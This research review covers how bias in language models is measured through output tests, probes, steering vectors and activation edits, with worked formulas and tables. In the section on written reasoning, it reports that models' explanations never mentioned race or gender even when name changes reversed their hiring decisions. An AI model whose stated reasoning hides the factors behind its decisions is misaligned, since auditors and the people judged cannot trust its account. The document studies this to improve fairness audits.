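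Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, showed why the bias score doesn't separate the two explanations. On questions that don't give enough information, the right answer is always "unknown", so every wrong answer names someone. The bias score is therefore 100 times the share of questions on which the model names someone, multiplied by the difference between the share of those answers that match the stereotype and the share that don't. If a model names someone on 90 per cent of the questions and 70 per cent of those answers match the stereotype, the score is 100 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 36. If steering makes it name someone on only 45 per cent of the questions, and 70 per cent of those answers still match the stereotype, the score falls to 18.

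They tested this with vectors that contrast stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, removing each activation's projection onto the vector. Here are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Dividing the score by the answer rate gives the last column, which shows how strongly the remaining answers lean towards the stereotype:

| Category | Bias score | Questions on which it names someone | Lean of those answers |
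|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 42.0 → 7.1 | 91.5% → 81.5% | 45.9 → 8.7 |
| Social class | 37.3 → 2.0 | 89.2% → 54.2% | 41.8 → 3.7 |
| Age | 34.4 → 10.1 | 97.9% → 65.2% | 35.1 → 15.5 |
| Religion | 7.5 → 7.2 | 84.5% → 48.5% | 8.9 → 14.8 |

For religion, the steered model's answers leaned further towards the stereotype, but its score fell slightly because it gave fewer answers. In the other three categories, the lean fell a great deal, so a lower answer rate explains only part of the improvement. The model may not have become fairer, though, because a model that guesses at random also has a lean of 0, and steering at this strength damaged Qwen badly. Its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 54.5 per cent to between 31.8 and 42.5 per cent, depending on the set-up.

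A different measure gives a less favourable result for age. With the vector applied, the share of all questions on which the model picked the stereotyped option fell from 50.9 to 43.0 per cent, but this was because the model answered fewer questions. Among those it still answered, the share rose from 51.5 to 55.2 per cent. The effect was specific to this vector, since a random vector of the same length left the overall share at 51.0 per cent and running the steering code at zero strength changed nothing.

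Steering also did not make the model more careful about evidence. Across six categories, it changed 23.1 per cent of answers to "unknown" when "unknown" was correct, and 20.8 per cent when the text named the right person. On religion questions with a clear answer, accuracy fell from 48.4 to 8.4 per cent.

The problem affects only some models and settings. The change in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the improvement in only 17 per cent of 99 combinations of model and settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the answer rate hardly changed, but the model's answers to questions that had a clear answer became less stereotyped in all six categories. Li and colleagues also did not retest the vectors from Siddique and colleagues, and some of the other results for those vectors are harder to explain by the model not answering. On CLEAR-Bias, a test whose sample question offers only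 two couples to choose between, the vectors raised the share of non-stereotyped answers by about 8 points. On StereoSet, where the third option is an irrelevant sentence, the average gain was only 1 point, and the score for religion fell.

Li and colleagues also designed a vector to change which person the model prefers without changing how often it answers "unknown". They calculated which small change to the activations would favour the non-stereotyped person over the stereotyped one, then subtracted the part that would make "unknown" more or less likely. In Qwen, this vector changed the share of "unknown" answers by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the ordinary one, and did almost no damage to general knowledge. It reduced stereotyped answers by 1.6 points, which is small but more than the ordinary vector's 0.4. Similar vectors without the subtraction worked about as well, so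 the benefit seems to come from targeting the preference directly. In Llama, where the ordinary vector already worked, the new one made the answers slightly more stereotyped.

Anyone who tests a debiasing vector on BBQ should therefore report how often the model answers, and give accuracy separately for questions with and without enough information. It is also worth comparing the vector with a plain instruction. On the age questions, a one-line prompt reduced stereotyped answers more than any of the vectors Li and colleagues tested against it. Less than half of that reduction came from the model choosing a different person.

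## Does a hidden link matter when outputs look fair?

A model's answers can become fairer while its activations still link a group with a trait. Some researchers think this hardly matters, because fairness concerns what a model does, and an association that never affects an answer harms nobody. Internal measures also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes early studies in which removing bias from word embeddings had weak or inconsistent effects on the systems that used them. According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), such findings have made researchers doubt whether internal measures are worthwhile.

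Others reply that researchers test a model in only a few contexts, and that a suppressed link can return in a new one. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 stopped agreeing with racist statements but made more stereotyped matches when "black" could also mean a colour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that internal measures have a poor record partly because earlier studies measured internal bias and output bias in different ways. With the same measure for both, biases in the original model did carry over to later tasks.

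Some products use a model's activations directly, so there is no written answer to check. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives image search and hiring tools as examples. In that study, models sometimes internally represented a babysitter in an ambiguous picture as female but described the person as male.

### When a small difference becomes a large one

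A hidden link affects a decision through two quantities. Let Δ be the distance that a change of group moves some internal score, such as the model's estimate of a person's competence. Let *k* be the change in the decision for each unit of that score. If the effect is roughly proportional and the group has no other influence, then

$$\text{output gap} = k\,\Delta$$

Suppose a Black name lowers the competence score by 0.2 units (Δ), and each unit changes the approval rate by 2 percentage points (*k*). The approval gap would be 0.4 points, which most tests would miss. If a different prompt raises *k* to 30, perhaps by telling the model to be very selective, the same hidden difference produces a gap of 6 points. The gap would also grow if stronger cues raised Δ.

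Probes and projections measure Δ, while steering measures *k*. A large value of either is not enough to make a model unfair, because the other may be close to zero.

### An internal score for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for both quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote one set of statements as if by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another as if by novices, then subtracted the average novice activations from the average expert activations to get an expertise direction. The statements describe only how much the user knows, so the researchers probably did not build a group stereotype into the direction.

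The models then process questions from 20 professions, each followed by a short statement about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The expertise score is the projection of the last activation onto the expertise direction.

For the visible outcome, Fuentes and Mueller used the reading level of the answer, since people tend to speak more simply to listeners who they think know less. They averaged two standard formulas:

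$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.39\,w + 11.8\,s - 15.59) + (15.79\,u + 0.0496\,w)\big]$$

Here *w* is the number of words per sentence, *s* is syllables per word, and *u* is the share of words that are not on a list of words ten-year-olds know. An answer with 15 words per sentence, 1.6 syllables per word and 30 per cent unfamiliar words scores about 7.3.

Steering towards expertise raised the reading level, and steering away lowered it. The score also responded to things that should matter. It was higher for adults than for children and, in nearly every profession, higher for users who worked in the relevant field.

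Race and gender affected the internal score more than they affected the reading level. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, and much lower scores to white men. These differences do not follow the usual stereotypes about competence.

Socioeconomic status affected both measures. In most professions, the models wrote more complex answers for users with a high income. If that holds for Gemma-2-9B, it writes more complex answers for rich users even though its expertise score is higher for poor ones. Something other than the expertise score would then have to explain why poor users get simpler answers.

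The evidence on race and gender is less clear than the paper's summary implies. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller describe systematic differences in the expertise score, but in a caption to the same results they report no significant differences by gender or race. The caption may refer only to reading levels, or to averages that hide differences within particular professions. The finding of hidden differences by race and gender is best treated as tentative until someone repeats the experiment.

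Fuentes and Mueller also had the models decide whether to hire candidates for a job in information technology. They used 111 CVs, each with four names that suggested a different combination of race and gender. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered towards expertise | Unsteered | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
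| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

Steering along the expertise direction can clearly change hiring decisions, although steering Gemma-2-9B upwards made no difference. But the direction may capture a generally good impression, because vectors for most other job-related traits, such as leadership and creativity, point in similar directions. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than hired ones, so its ordinary decisions don't seem to depend on the score as steering suggests.

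The hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals did differ, but their detailed results show no significant difference in those signals either. For instance, Gemma-2-9B's average expertise scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3 across the four groups. The hiring experiment therefore supports a large *k*, at least in one direction, but not a hidden Δ.

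### Equal mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England looked for a hidden link behind mortgage decisions. They gave 1,500 pairs of applications to Gemma-3-12B. Both applications in a pair had the same finances, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the white-named applicants and 27.13 per cent of the Black-named ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. These counts make an average gap in approval rates of more than about 0.8 percentage points unlikely for applications like these.

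The researchers then subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference, which they call *μ*, grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe the growth as amplification of the racial signal, but the activations grew too. *μ* was about 1 per cent of their size both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

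The researchers tested whether the signal could change decisions by adding multiples of *μ* to the model's activations for 32 white-named applicants it had approved. Between layers 18 and 24, a strength of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction had far less effect on approved Black-named applicants, and steering rarely turned a denial into an approval for either group.

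These strengths are very large. Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activation by *μ* on average, which is a strength of 1, and that swap changed almost no decisions. At a strength of 40, the push is about 40 per cent as large as the activation. The experiment shows what an extreme push can do, but not whether several cues to race in a real application, such as a name, a dialect and an address, could together produce a push close to that size.

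Tripathy and Buckmann also took vectors from late layers and injected them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all the approvals at a strength of only 10, which they see as evidence that the late signal is still relevant to the decision. But they compared the vectors at equal strengths rather than equal lengths, and the late vector is much longer, so its length may explain part of its greater effect.

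The direction of the effect also varied by model. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering mainly changed decisions about Black-named applicants. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable reversals, because the model became incoherent and often failed to give either of the two permitted answers. A stereotype learned from web text alone would not easily explain these differences between models, or those in the people that models invented from personality scores.

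The researchers searched four layers of Gemma-3 for sparse autoencoder features that responded to the applicant's race, but the features that differed most between the paired applications had no clear racial meaning. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may have been too small. Ahsan and Wallace did find a feature for Black patients in a related model, but they used hospital notes, which contained much more text about each person than just a name. An auditor who finds no race feature therefore can't conclude that the model ignores race.

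Tripathy and Buckmann also produced the approval gap with instructions that did not explicitly call for racial bias, and with a little further training. Both methods rewarded a gap, so they show that someone can make the model discriminate by name, but not that it would start doing so in ordinary use.

### Steering as an audit

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, by Cyberey, Ji and Evans, presents a formal audit based on steering. The auditor first describes where the model will be used, states a requirement (for example, that gender must not affect a credit rating) and writes test cases. The auditor then makes a steering vector for the demographic group, steers the model with it, and checks whether the effect is below an agreed limit.

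The steering removes any gender signal already present and then adds a chosen amount, λ:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

Here *v̂* is the vector *v* scaled to length 1, and *ρ* is how far the activation already extends along *v̂*, measured from the average for neutral texts. The auditor varies λ from −1 to 1 and fits a line to the model's answers. If the probability of a "bad credit" rating is 43, 40 and 37 per cent at λ = −1, 0 and 1, the slope is −3 percentage points per unit of λ.

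When the researchers stated the applicant's gender in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B rated men as bad risks only 0.7 points more often than women. With steering, the slope was 5.1 points in the same direction. The first figure is a gap between two groups and the second is a rate of change, so they are not quite comparable.

Some of the 5.1 points could also come from the stereotyped sentences used to make the gender vector. A second vector, made from texts by people who had stated their gender, gave 4.8 points in Llama, so the stereotyped sentences probably don't explain the whole effect in that model. In Ministral-8B, however, switching to the second vector reduced the slope from 2.4 to 0.9.

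A test with names gave the audit some support. The researchers removed the stated gender and gave each applicant a first name. Llama's gap was 0.5 points when they left out only the most ambiguous names, and it rose to 4.3 when they used only names that Americans give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. In Fin-Llama3, a version adapted for finance, stating the gender made women look like worse risks by 1.1 points, while the names and both steering vectors produced gaps in the opposite direction. Steering had thus correctly predicted a gap that the first output test missed. But the name test also measures outputs, so anyone who chose strong enough cues could have found the gap without examining the model's internals.

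The results for race were less consistent. In one task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant on the basis of a short text. The table shows how many percentage points higher the conviction rate was for Black defendants, or the slope towards "Black" in the case of steering:

| Model | Race stated | Dialect | Vector from dialect texts | Vector from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
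| Llama-3.1-8B | −14.4 | −1.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −7.8 | −0.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.4 | −1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | −14.7 | 2.9 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues point out that the two vectors always show the same direction of bias, whereas the two output tests can differ. Both vectors could still be wrong, because in the three general-purpose models they predict more convictions for Black defendants, while both output tests show fewer. The largest figure, for the legal model Saul-7B, falls from 19.7 to 4.6 with a different vector, possibly because the two vectors come from different layers.

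The audit found little bias in most models on university admissions and medical questions, where gaps were less than 1 point with either method. Steering left the influence of other facts about credit applicants almost unchanged, while adding names altered it somewhat more. This is an advantage of steering, since a name can bring in other associations.

### Hiring with a realistic prompt

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that bias can depend on context. The researchers asked models whether to interview job candidates, changing only the names on real CVs, and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. With a short prompt, the instructions worked, and four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description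 of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points.

Well-known commercial models behaved similarly. When the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in that last test, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it. Testing with the short prompt alone would not have predicted this pattern.

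All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The result supports the claim that a model whose outputs are fair in one context may not be fair in another, but it doesn't show a return to an old stereotype. The models may have overcorrected, as Suresh suggested for the personas of low social status. In the salary experiment by Born and colleagues, newer models favoured men, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the task or the model.

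Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations to remove the difference between groups. They found directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial prompts. For each direction *u*, they calculated the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average projections and moved every activation to it:

$$h' = h - (\langle h, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

If the average projection is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, *b* is 4, and the edit sets every candidate's projection to 4. Applying the edit in every layer reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

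The edit also reduced the gap when the only hint of race in the CV was membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges may also differ in prestige, but the edit used directions for race and gender that came from other texts, so its effect suggests that the models had inferred race. In these experiments, the internal group concept influenced the decisions, but the edit did not show which trait, if any, linked the group to the decision.

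### What the written reasoning shows

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations of biased decisions. They also looked at 63 CVs for which changing the name had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

The reasoning can still carry the bias. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen3-8B reasoned about eight of these CVs, chosen because the model's decisions about them varied from run to run. For each CV and each of four names, they generated 500 samples of reasoning and grouped similar sentences together. They also had the model continue from different points in its reasoning to measure how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. For example,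 calling a candidate overqualified often led to a rejection.

They then compared the model's written reasoning about Black women with its reasoning about white men, using a regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions the reasoning explained. On average, it accounted for 77.5 per cent of the effect of ethnicity and gender. If one group's interview rate were 10 percentage points higher, differences in the reasoning would account for about 7.75 points, leaving 2.25 unexplained.

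The estimate is rough because it comes from one small model, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The regression also can't prove that the sentences caused the decisions, because a model that is already likely to reject a candidate may be more likely to write that the candidate is overqualified. Even so, comparing hundreds of explanations could show that the model calls one group overqualified more often, even though a person who reads only one may see nothing wrong with it.

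Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce bias either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tried it with five open models on four tests of gender bias, where the right answer was always that one can't tell. It raised Llama3-8B's share of right answers on BBQ from 43 to 76 per cent, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's share on StereoSet from 78 to 69 per cent.

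The researchers also trained probes that could usually predict from the activations whether the model would choose a stereotyped answer, and concluded that gender bias remains inside the model. But these probes may have detected only the answer the model was about to give. An internal difference between groups that get the same answer is stronger evidence of a hidden link.

### Combining output tests and internal tests

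Tripathy and Buckmann propose testing both a model's outputs and its internal representations. The output tests should come first because they measure the decisions that affect people and work on commercial models whose activations are not public. An auditor should use the full prompt the product will use and vary the demographic group using several cues, including strong ones. The realistic hiring prompts and the most gendered names both revealed gaps that simpler tests missed.

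The format of the task also needs to vary. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI gave seven models tasks that ranged from choosing a leader to completing a sentence. When GPT-5.4-mini answered, it picked the stereotyped option every time in the leader task but only 57 per cent of the time in the sentence task. Results from one format may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

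If the auditor has access to the activations, the next step is to measure Δ and *k* in each context. The steering strength should match the shifts that real cues produce, since a push 40 times as large may never occur in use. Here is an invented example for a lender, with gaps in percentage points of approval:

| Context | Δ | *k* | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, names | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
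| Full prompt, names | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Full prompt, dialect | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The first context looks fair only because the decision hardly depends on the score. In the second, the prediction matches the measured gap, so the hidden link is a plausible cause. The auditor could check this by removing the group direction, as Karvonen and Marks did, and seeing whether the gap closes. In the third, the prediction is much too high. The score may be responding to spelling rather than to the applicant's group, or another part of the model may be counteracting the link. The auditor would need more tests before attributing the remaining 2 points to the link.

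Output tests will miss any gap that appears only in contexts nobody tested. They can also miss two effects that cancel out, such as an old stereotype and a later overcorrection, until a new prompt weakens one of them. Averaging results across professions can hide a gap if a model favours one group in some professions and another group in others.

Internal tests can also miss links, because they examine only the directions and layers that the auditor has chosen. Probes that work in the laboratory can fail in use, as the probes for users' attributes did on real chats. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that probes detected bias perfectly on matched pairs of texts (a score of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. A model may also need to recognise groups for legitimate tasks, so finding a group in its activations is no reason to fail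 it.

An auditor who finds a gap in realistic decisions should treat it as a fault, even if the internal tests detect nothing. If only the internal tests raise concern, it makes sense to test more contexts, starting with those that raise Δ or *k*, and to repeat the output tests whenever the prompt or the model changes.
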